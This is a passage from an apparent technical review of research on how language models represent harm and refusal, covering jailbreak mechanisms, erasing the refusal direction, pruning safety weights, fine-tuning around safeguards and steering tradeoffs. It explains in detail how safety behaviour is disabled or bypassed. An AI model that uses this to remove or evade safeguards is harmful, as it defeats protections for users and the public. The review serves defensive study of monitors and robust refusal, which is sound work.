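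In Swain and Dutta's illustration, the suppressing features are story features, which a request for fiction activates. Removing them as a defence would presumably make the model worse at writing stories. If the illustration is typical, this class of attack works through useful features, and the weakness is in their connection to the safety features.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues did not establish what the refusal direction represents, but suggested that it might be harm or danger. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that harmfulness has its own direction, separate from refusal. This matters to a defender because an attack that only stops the model from refusing may not change the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful.

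They compared activations at two places in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the formatting tokens after it. The informative cases were harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. By the last formatting token, they resembled those for harmless requests the model had accepted. The earlier token therefore mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse it. The later token is among the tokens that the suffixes in Ben-Tov and colleagues' study took over.

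Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we can't distinguish the two directions by refusals alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request about whether it could cause harm. Without steering, the model answered no for harmless requests. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, but steering along the refusal direction generally did not. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

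In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also found that harm and refusal have separate features, and that the harm features act on the refusal features. When they suppressed the harm features in Gemma 2 2B, the probability that the answer began with "I", as refusals usually do, fell by 0.71. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 0.37 with the harm features suppressed and by 0.04 with random features suppressed.

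An attack can therefore interfere with the judgement of harm, the step from judgement to refusal, or both. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals under three classes of attack. The table gives their results for a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
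| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Request framed with a persona | High | Low | High |
| Request reworded by another model | Low | High | High |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The model answered the reworded requests even though their refusal signal was high, which suggests that a high signal does not always lead to refusal. When researchers can control behaviour by intervening on a direction, measuring that direction may still be a less reliable way to predict behaviour. The separation between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In the middle layers of the same model, the two directions largely coincide, so an intervention there would affect both.

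Chua and colleagues interpret the last column as evidence that the model detects harmful content while writing it. But they obtained the direction for that column by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it might respond to any harmful text, whoever wrote it. Under either interpretation, the activations contain a signal of harmful content that doesn't stop the model from writing it.

A defender can use the harm signal without changing the model. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies requests by this signal. On persuasion attacks against Qwen2, it was correct 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the task. Models adversarially fine-tuned to accept harmful requests also still represented those requests as harmful.

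*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. In a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a monitor that read the harm direction caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms. Adding that direction to the activations to restore refusal was much less selective. At the best settings, it restored refusal on 71–83% of those prompts, but the model then also refused 40–50% of harmless ones.

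Monitoring leaves the activations unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the model's abilities, although false alarms still inconvenience users. But it doesn't remove the weakness, and a monitor that checks only the prompt would be unreliable against the two classes of attack in the table that lower the harm signal before the answer begins.

### Do different attacks share a mechanism?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested whether different types of jailbreak push activations in the same direction, which would leave a defender only one direction to deal with. For each type, they averaged the change in activations caused by adding the jailbreak to a harmful request. In the four chat models they studied, the resulting vectors all pointed partly the same way, and most cosine similarities were between 0.4 and 0.6.

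They then subtracted each vector while the model processed jailbreaks that had succeeded, including jailbreaks of other types. Every vector reduced the average success rate from 100% to below 14%, and in most cases to below 5%. A vector taken from meaningless suffixes also reduced the success of role-play attacks and other readable prompts.

Subtracting a random vector of the same length also lowered the success rate, to between 57% and 71% depending on the model, but some of those attacks failed only because the answer was garbled. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors lowered the rate much further and usually produced a clear refusal, so these vectors capture something that the attacks have in common.

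One possible explanation is that jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Most successful jailbreaks did weaken this signal, but larger reductions didn't reliably go with higher success rates. On Qwen1.5 14B, one role-play attack succeeded 97% of the time even though it reduced the signal comparatively little.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found no universal signature of a successful jailbreak. The study trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes were highly accurate, but the features they relied on were non-linear and differed between attack types and between models. Non-linear probes were only modestly more accurate than linear ones, but the two kinds had substantially different effects when used to change the model's behaviour.

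These results are compatible if attacks differ in how they start but have a similar final effect. A persona, a disguise and a meaningless suffix affect different features early on, but each has to stop the model from refusing. A vector averaged over many successful attacks would retain that common effect, while a probe trained to predict success could pick up the features specific to each type of attack. Subtracting the common vector may then do little more than push the model back towards refusal. That would explain why one vector blocks so many attacks, and why over-refusal would be a likely side effect.

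Removing the separate routes would mean handling each attack and each model individually, and some of the routes may be useful. *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that some features of ordinary, benign data also act as adversarial features in language models, which is the closest counterpart to what Ilyas and colleagues found in images.

### How much ability survives an attack

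If a jailbreak damaged a model's reasoning while disabling refusal, it would be less dangerous, and the damage would suggest that refusal and ability are hard to separate. Nikolić and co-workers defined the "jailbreak tax" in 2025 as the share of its performance that a model loses when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 study tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The loss ranged from almost nothing for some attacks to more than 90% for those in which another model rephrases the request.

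Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encode the text. The jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points). They reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, by 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when it was allowed its maximum amount of thinking.

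Much of the difference came from whether the model could decode the text. In a sample of transcripts from three of the models, decoding success and accuracy had a correlation of 0.79, and one of the stronger models read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without a cipher lowered performance by less than 10% for every model above Haiku. One of the smallest drops, only 2% for Opus 4.6, came from an attack that an automated search had tuned against Anthropic's external safety filters.

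Performance fell more on tasks that needed reasoning than on recall. Across the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that requires almost no reasoning. Zhu and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive because they used only five benchmarks, which also differ in length and format. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%, so multiple-choice scores may understate the loss on extended work.

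The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures. Both found attacks that caused almost no loss of capability, and the later study left out the rephrasing attacks that had caused the largest losses in the earlier one. Its new finding is that the loss depends on the model as well as the attack, and tends to be smaller in more capable models.

Zhu and colleagues asked harmless questions, which the models had no reason to refuse, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. The experiment therefore measures how much the attack text interferes with answering, on the assumption that it would interfere equally with answers to harmful questions. If so, a successful jailbreak can stop the model from refusing while leaving most of its ability available to the attacker.

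That is evidence that refusal can be bypassed separately from other abilities. It is only weak evidence about whether the model could work without the features or directions that the attack used, because an attacked model still has all of them. An attack along a direction can do little damage even when removing that direction would do a lot. In the earlier worked example, where an exploitable direction v and a useful direction w had a cosine of 0.8, ablating v left only 36% of the signal along w. An attack that adds 0.1 along v shifts the reading of a useful feature with strength 1 by 0.08, or 8%.

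Some jailbreaks get a harmful request past a model's safety training by encoding it. They work on capable models because those models are good at decoding text. Removing this skill would stop the attack, but the model could no longer read encoded text for other users.

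## Do safety and competence occupy separate parts of a language model?

Chat models usually learn to refuse after they have learned to read, reason and follow instructions. If safety training adds a separate component, developers could repair it without disturbing the rest of the model. If it reuses parts that other abilities need, changes to safety will affect those abilities, and vice versa. There is good evidence for both possibilities, partly because researchers have looked in different places.

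### Removing refusal from 13 models

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They disabled refusal by erasing the direction and made the models refuse harmless requests by adding it. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

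The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after the direction was erased from the largest model in each family. ARC consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that people may answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
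| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores on the first three tests changed only slightly, some rising and some falling, but TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. Some change on TruthfulQA is unsurprising because it covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

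Part of the TruthfulQA loss came from an imprecise estimate of the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions with an optimiser that penalised any change in answers to harmless requests. Across seven newer models, erasing the usual direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the optimised one.

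Knowledge scores have also changed little in more recent models. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) repeated the MMLU test on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and five scores changed by less than a point. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, which could be chance in a sample of 1,000 questions.

Models that reason at length are the main exception. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four of them on competition mathematics, difficult science questions and hard reasoning puzzles, and scores generally fell after the ablation. The ablated direction came from the text of the models' reasoning and had a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, so it may have contained more than refusal.

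Arditi and colleagues chose each refusal direction from many candidates, partly because removing it had little effect on other behaviour. Their result shows that such a direction exists, but removing other directions related to refusal may have larger side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues found that most of the candidates had large side effects in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family.

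Multiple-choice tests may also be poor at detecting damage from removing the refusal direction. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without answer options. For questions the model usually refused, its activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with the refusal direction when there were no options. With options, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts, and the model almost never refused. Removing the direction when options were present left the model's choice of letter essentially unchanged.

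MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice tests too, so their scores might hold up even if the direction mattered for longer answers. GSM8K requires the model to work out and write an answer, and its scores also held up.

The same experiment suggests that refusal is separate from knowledge, and that the model still had the knowledge it declined to give. When given options, it was right about as often on questions it usually refused as on questions it never refused.

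### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in Llama 2 7B Chat contributed to refusing harmful requests and how much to following ordinary instructions. (This Wei is not the first author of *Jailbroken*.) They then removed weights that ranked high for refusal but not for following instructions.

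Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way made the model answer nearly every harmful request. Its average accuracy on six language tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Accuracy may have fallen by several points, but it fell less than the refusal rate did.

Removing the weights that ranked highest for refusal, without sparing those that also mattered for following instructions, lowered accuracy to about 35%, roughly what guessing would score on these tasks. Refusal therefore relied heavily on weights that the model also needed for other tasks, but it also relied on a few that mattered mainly for refusal, and removing those few was enough to disable it.

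The overlap was greater in the attention layers than in the layers that process each token separately, so a defender might find it easier to isolate refusal in the latter.

Results for individual neurons are similar. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined ten models that accept both images and text. Each had 48 to 130 neurons that supported refusal of harmful text, about 0.01% of the total. Silencing them reduced refusals by 9–33%, while MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. But most refusals remained, and repeated searches found backup neurons that the dominant ones had masked. With harmful images, the search found at most nine neurons per model, in no consistent location.

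### How many directions control refusal?

Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions can control refusal in the same model. They looked for sets of perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ negative and at least one above zero

works as a refusal direction. Adding r must make refusal more likely, and erasing it must stop refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests alone. Such a set of combinations is a cone, and they call it a concept cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Control weakened as dimensions were added, but less so in larger models, which have more room for perpendicular directions.

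A single comparison could produce such a cone. Suppose a model refuses when b₁·h + b₂·h exceeds 1, and a harmful request gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Erasing b₁ or b₂ leaves 0.6, so the model answers. Erasing any direction between them leaves 0.6 or less, and adding any of these directions raises the total. An experimenter would therefore find a two-dimensional cone.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers process them together. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one refusal direction weakened another, perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if erasing either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

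Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately met this condition and still controlled refusal, although each new one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together disabled refusal more often than erasing the usual direction. They conclude that refusal has several distinct mechanisms, but the results would also fit a single decision that adds up several independent signals. Either way, protecting one direction may not be enough. In the example above, an attacker who can't change b₁·h can still stop the refusal by reducing b₂·h to zero.

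Different reasons for refusing also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests with missing information and requests for things a model can't do. The cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma 2 9B, erasing any one of them undid at most 14% of refusals in a test pool drawn from all the categories. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 undid 81%. The categories seem to share a core of features, with others determining how the model phrases its refusal.

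In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues asked how many dimensions are needed to control a behaviour reliably. They counted a behaviour as controllable in t dimensions if t dimensions were enough both to cause it and to suppress it, and adding more made little difference. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one dimension was enough for the refusals that safety training produces.

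Wang and colleagues instructed the models to decline every request, including harmless ones such as explaining nuclear fission and fusion. Erasing the safety direction, a single dimension, did little to stop these refusals. Erasing five dimensions derived from examples of general refusal did not control them reliably either. It was ineffective in Llama, and in Qwen it stopped some refusals but made many answers incoherent.

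Wang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen result may reflect entanglement between safety and general abilities. That would make sense, because a model that refuses on command is following an instruction, which most other tasks also require. However, they derived the safety directions from harmful and harmless requests, but the general directions from completed refusals and answers. A direction measured after a response may represent the text of a refusal without controlling the decision to refuse, which could explain the failure in Llama.

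Arditi and colleagues had seen a hint that Llama 2 has a second route to refusal. After they erased the refusal direction, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to 4.4% with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Qwen models showed no such difference, and the wording of the prompts did not fully explain why.

### Filtering harm out of fine-tuning

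The strongest evidence that safety and competence are entangled comes from experiments on how training changes a model's weights. Developers often fine-tune a chat model on new data to teach it a skill, and a few harmful examples in that data can weaken the model's safety. If safety had its own set of directions in the weights, a developer could remove the harmful part of the weight change and keep the new skill.

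Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the values before safety and instruction training from the values after it. They then found the directions in which this difference was largest. Let the columns of U be the k leading directions, perpendicular and of length one, and let Δ be the change that later fine-tuning makes to the same matrix. The part of Δ that lies along these directions is

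UUᵀΔ

and the part that remains after removing them is

Δ − UUᵀΔ

This is the same projection as in ablation, applied to a change in weights and to many directions at once.

Researchers first fine-tuned models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change along the leading directions. These directions held no larger a share of the change from harmful training than of the change from mathematics training. But changes along them had more effect than changes along random directions, raising mathematics scores after mathematics training and harmfulness after harmful training. The model therefore seems generally sensitive to changes along these directions.

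In the more realistic test, the training data was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues removed part of the change that fine-tuning made to each model, then measured accuracy on GSM8K and had another model rate the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. The table shows results for each model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning with half of the directions removed from the change, and after fine-tuning with the whole change kept.

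| Model | GSM8K accuracy: before, half removed, whole change | Harmfulness: before, half removed, whole change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47%, 55%, 60% | 1.55, 1.80, 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61%, 65%, 73% | 1.47, 1.69, 1.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74%, 75%, 81% | 1.30, 1.60, 1.96 |

Filtering reduced both harmfulness and the gain in mathematics. Removing the leading directions lowered mathematical accuracy more than removing random ones did, while reducing harmfulness by a similar amount. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same pattern when they derived the directions from training on safety alone and when they filtered individual layers.

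They also looked for a safety subspace by measuring how much the weight changes from different kinds of training overlap. To compare two changes, they took the main directions of each, added up the squared cosines between every pair of directions across the two sets, and divided by the number of directions in the smaller set. The result is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 for identical ones. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with mathematical fine-tuning than with the original safety and instruction training. Harmful prompts did not produce a distinct set of main directions in the activations.

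This measure could easily miss a single refusal direction. Two sets of 100 directions that share exactly one, and are otherwise perpendicular, have an overlap of 0.01, which is less than the 0.024 expected for two random sets of that size in 4,096 dimensions. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured activations at the last token of the answer, but the refusal direction is clearest just before the answer begins. Their results are evidence against a large subspace devoted to safety, but they are compatible with one small signal that controls refusal.

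### Neurons that serve safety and helpfulness

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after safety training and ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed. They then copied activations from the safety-trained model into the original as it generated text. Copying the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, gave the original model over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety. Copying the activations of random neurons had no such effect.

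They also trained versions of the same models to be more helpful. About 15,000 neurons were important to both kinds of training, while the neurons important for reasoning were largely different. They then copied the shared neurons' activations between the safety-trained and helpfulness-trained versions to see whether these neurons affected both behaviours. Separate scoring models rated the answers for harm, where lower is safer, and for helpfulness.

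| Model | Helpful activations copied into the safety-trained version | Safe activations copied into the helpfulness-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Harm +9.7, helpfulness +9.3 | Harm −12.9, helpfulness −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Harm +7.4, helpfulness +7.3 | Harm −11.9, helpfulness −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Harm +2.8, helpfulness +2.1 | Harm −8.3, helpfulness −2.9 |

These effects are large, given that safety training itself lowered Llama 2's harm score on the same prompts by 9.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety and helpfulness conflict because they require different activations from the same neurons.

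However, the experiment measured helpfulness on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A refusal to such a prompt is bound to seem less helpful, even if the model's abilities are intact. The experiment therefore shows that safety is entangled with willingness to help, which is different from competence at mathematics or programming. The separate reasoning neurons suggest that safety overlaps less with those abilities.

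### Where the model computes a signal and where it reads it

Most of the evidence that safety and competence are separate concerns a signal near the end of a model's computation, while most of the evidence that they are entangled concerns the parts that produce that signal. Wei and colleagues point out that to refuse to help with fraud, a model must understand the request and recognise that fraud is illegal. It needs the same understanding to explain how to avoid fraud.

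Suppose early layers compute features f₁ to f_m, and a later layer combines them into a refusal signal

s = g(f₁, f₂, …, f_m)

which it writes along a direction r. Erasing r removes s but leaves the features available for other purposes. On ordinary requests s is weak anyway, so little else changes. Disabling the features would also remove s, but it would damage every other ability that uses them.

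This would explain why Wei and colleagues got such different results from one model. Removing weights that mattered mainly for refusal left most of its accuracy intact, while removing all the weights most important for refusal reduced its accuracy to chance. It also fits the earlier finding that models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. Fine-tuning can change the shared computation as well as the final signal, so filtering its effects is harder than erasing one direction.

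The account combines results from different models and methods, so it remains an inference. A direct test would trace the refusal signal backwards through one model and measure, at each layer, how much ability the model loses when whatever produces the signal is removed. If the account is right, the loss should be larger at earlier layers.

### Why a working check is harder to build than to remove

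Disabling refusal requires only that the model treat every request alike. Suppose the model refuses a request x when its refusal signal s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Erasing the refusal direction sets s(x) to zero for every request, so the model never refuses. Adding a large enough constant to s(x) makes the model refuse everything, and neither edit uses any information about the request.

A robust check needs the score s(x) to exceed the threshold t for every harmful request, however an attacker words it, and to stay below t for every harmless one. Telling the two apart depends on how well the model understands what the user is asking for. Reliable refusal might also take little of the model's capacity, but that needs separate evidence.

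Wei and colleagues tried to preserve refusal by freezing the weights it depended on. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on only 10 ordinary examples made it answer 53% of harmful requests. Freezing the 67% of weights that mattered most for refusal reduced this to 23%. With 100 examples, freezing the same weights reduced it only from 94% to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism, so the model could answer harmful requests with most of that mechanism intact.

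In the multiple-choice experiment, the refusal direction was also intact but had little effect. Epifantsev and colleagues tried to restore refusal in Llama 3.1 8B by disabling ten attention heads that help the model choose an answer letter. The probability that the model would begin with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while the probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 64%. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. Weakening a useful mechanism therefore strengthened refusal slightly, but with a substantial loss of accuracy.

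In another experiment, Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered least for refusal, on the theory that some of them might work against it. Llama 2 7B Chat became slightly more resistant to two classes of attack, and its average accuracy stayed above 50%. But they had prepared the adversarial suffixes for the original model, so an attacker who prepared new ones for the edited model might cancel the gain.

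## Does pushing a model toward refusal damage its other abilities?

Erasing the refusal direction disables a safeguard, but most models lose little knowledge or mathematical ability. A defender instead wants to make the refusal signal too strong for an attack to suppress. The simplest way is to push every activation toward refusal by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. Models treated this way refuse many more harmful requests but also get many more ordinary questions wrong.

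### Forcing one feature on

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. To find features that control refusal, they examined a single answer in which the model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb. Fifty-two features were active on at least two tokens of that answer. They forced each of these features on in turn while the model answered 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. Feature 22373 increased refusals of harmful prompts the most.

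Forcing a feature on means fixing its strength z at a constant c for every token. O'Brien and colleagues call this clamping, although it sets one value where the clamp described earlier only enforces a range. The edit is

h′ = h + (c − z) d

where d is the feature's direction in the residual stream. Wherever the feature would have been inactive, z is 0 and the edit simply adds c d.

Clamping was compared with two other methods: a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and an intervention that made 64 attention heads give that prompt more weight. The refusal rates are for WildGuard.

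| Intervention | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
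| Both features at 12 | 98.8% | 90.3% | 26.0% | 8.3% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain its lower test scores. Accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, and the model chose option C far more often than any other. The autoencoder doesn't explain the drop either, because replacing the activations with its reconstruction, without changing any feature, left MMLU at 66.5% and GSM8K at 85.7%.

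Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly. Clamping one of its features at 2.5 raised refusal of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%. Clamping another feature at 8 reduced MMLU to 1.7%. Guessing would get 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in a form the test could score.

The system prompt cut the success rate of an attack that escalates over several turns from 55.9% to 29.4%, compared with 32.6% for feature 22373 at 12. The prompt barely lowered scores on the two tests, but it raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 21.6% to 55.2%.

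### Shared features, or too hard a push?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general ability. But any large constant push might do similar damage by moving activations outside the range later layers were trained on, even if refusal and mathematics shared no features.

One of their experiments favours this second explanation. They amplified a feature that makes Phi-3 Mini discuss Western philosophy whatever the prompt, and test scores could fall even further than with the refusal feature. They conclude that the losses reflect a limitation of feature steering in general, not a conflict between safety and ability. With the philosophy feature set to 12, the model almost stopped distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. It refused 34% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the harmless ones in the 250-prompt sample, compared with 58% and 6% without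 steering.

The damage depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. Features 22373 and 20528 both control refusal, and clamping either at 12 moves activations by about the same distance, but one clamp lowered the MMLU score by 33 points and the other by 11. With only one unrelated feature for comparison, we can't tell whether refusal features do more damage than the average feature.

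The attention experiment gives a better hint that refusal and other abilities are entangled. When the team steered heads that had little effect on a multiple-choice test, refusal barely rose, from 69.5% to 70.8%. This agrees with Wei, Huang and colleagues' finding that refusal and other abilities overlap more in attention layers.

Steering along random directions would be a more systematic control. *How Far Can You Steer?* used this control at 109 steering settings across four models and seven behaviours, including refusal. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The increase therefore depends on the vector's direction, but this comparison didn't test whether the loss of other abilities also depends on it.

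The study's other measurements fit the idea that large pushes do general damage. The study chose settings intended to keep losses on MMLU and two other tests within 3 points, then ran tests that hadn't been used to choose them. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average, and it tended to rise more when the push was larger relative to the activations (rank correlation 0.82). GSM8K scores fell by 10.2 points on average, but the test used only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a statistically clear drop. The vectors meant to increase refusal failed to do so in open-ended answers, where the average refusal score went from 2.62 to 2.51 on a four-point scale.

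Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, developed the out-of-range explanation into a model. They gave two language models pairs of matching answers, one expressing a target concept and one its opposite, and used each pair's total probability as a measure of coherent, relevant output. This probability peaked near zero steering strength and fell in both directions, whether the researchers steered activations or changed weights. However, their analysis assumes that the preference for a concept is independent of general ability, so a good fit to the curves can't rule out that the two share features.

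Steering vectors are often long enough that they could plausibly damage other abilities by pushing activations far from typical ones. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the vectors often need to be at least as long as the activations themselves. It proposes moving each steered activation back toward typical ones while preserving the concept that the vector adds. If this restores an ability that steering damaged, the concept was probably not the cause.

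The direction of the push also appears to matter. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang and colleagues found that some weak pushes improved scores on unrelated tests and that pushing the opposite way removed or reversed the improvement, whereas general damage would lower scores in both directions.

### Why the gain is linear and the loss quadratic

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved that weak steering can change behaviour a lot while costing little ability. A language model gives each possible answer a score, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Suppose steering at strength s raises the score of every wanted answer by at least 2gs relative to every unwanted one. The odds of a wanted answer are then multiplied by at least e^(2gs). If B is the probability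 of a wanted answer minus that of an unwanted one, this gives

B(s) ≥ tanh(g s + arctanh B(0))

For small s, this bound is nearly a straight line with slope g(1 − B(0)²). It flattens as B approaches 1.

Now take an unrelated question that the model answers correctly with probability P₀. Steering changes the score of each wrong answer i, relative to the right one, by s xᵢ. Assume that xᵢ is random, with mean zero and standard deviation k. The weight of that wrong answer is then multiplied by

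e^(s xᵢ) ≈ 1 + s xᵢ + s² xᵢ²/2

Across many wrong answers, the linear terms cancel because some are positive and some negative. The squared terms are never negative, so they add up, and the probability of a correct answer becomes roughly

P(s) ≈ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + k²s²/2))

For small s, the loss is about P₀(1 − P₀)k²s²/2, so doubling the push doubles the gain but quadruples the loss. The actual theorem gives an upper bound on P(s), with extra factors that make the bound looser. It applies to the T most likely tokens and holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for ten tokens.

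Fitting the bounds to Llama 2 13B and its chat version gave g between 0.5 and 3 and k between 0.33 and 0.66. The table uses g = 1 and k = 0.5 for a model that initially gives the wanted answer 25% of the time and has 80% accuracy.

| Strength s | Wanted answers | Correct answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 71% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 95% | 72.7% |
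| 4 | 99.9% | 57.1% |

Going from 0 to 1 increases wanted behaviour by 46 points and lowers accuracy by 2, while going from 2 to 4 increases wanted behaviour by only 5 points and lowers accuracy by almost 16.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The change in the final layer is proportional to s, which Wolf and colleagues confirmed for small pushes.
- Steering favours wanted answers over unwanted ones by a clear margin on every prompt. An attacker could look for prompts where it doesn't.
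- On unrelated questions, steering acts as random noise that favours neither right nor wrong answers.

To check the last assumption, Wolf and colleagues steered with vectors for racism and harmfulness while the models answered questions on subjects such as international law and medical genetics. The changes in the scores of the ten most likely tokens were approximately normally distributed. Accuracy on these questions and performance on programming problems were both highest when the steering strength was near zero, and fell roughly parabolically as it increased.

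The theorem's third assumption rules out features shared by refusal and ability, so the theorem shows that ability can fall quadratically without them. A parabolic loss is therefore not evidence of shared features.

The theory may also explain why weaker clamps on Phi-3 Mini did so little damage to its other abilities. Clamping both refusal features at 4 reduced the success of adversarial suffixes from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. But O'Brien and colleagues had made the suffixes for the unsteered model. Attacks that reworded the request were harder to stop. Clamping feature 22373 at 6 reduced their success only from 91.4% to 82.0%, and reducing it to 10.0% required a clamp of 12.

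The quadratic formula no longer fits between clamps of 10 and 12. A quadratic drop in MMLU score would grow by 44% over that range, but the actual drop more than tripled, from 10 points to 33. Such a sudden change looks more like later layers failing on unfamiliar activations than like random noise accumulating gradually.

### Harmless steering can weaken refusal

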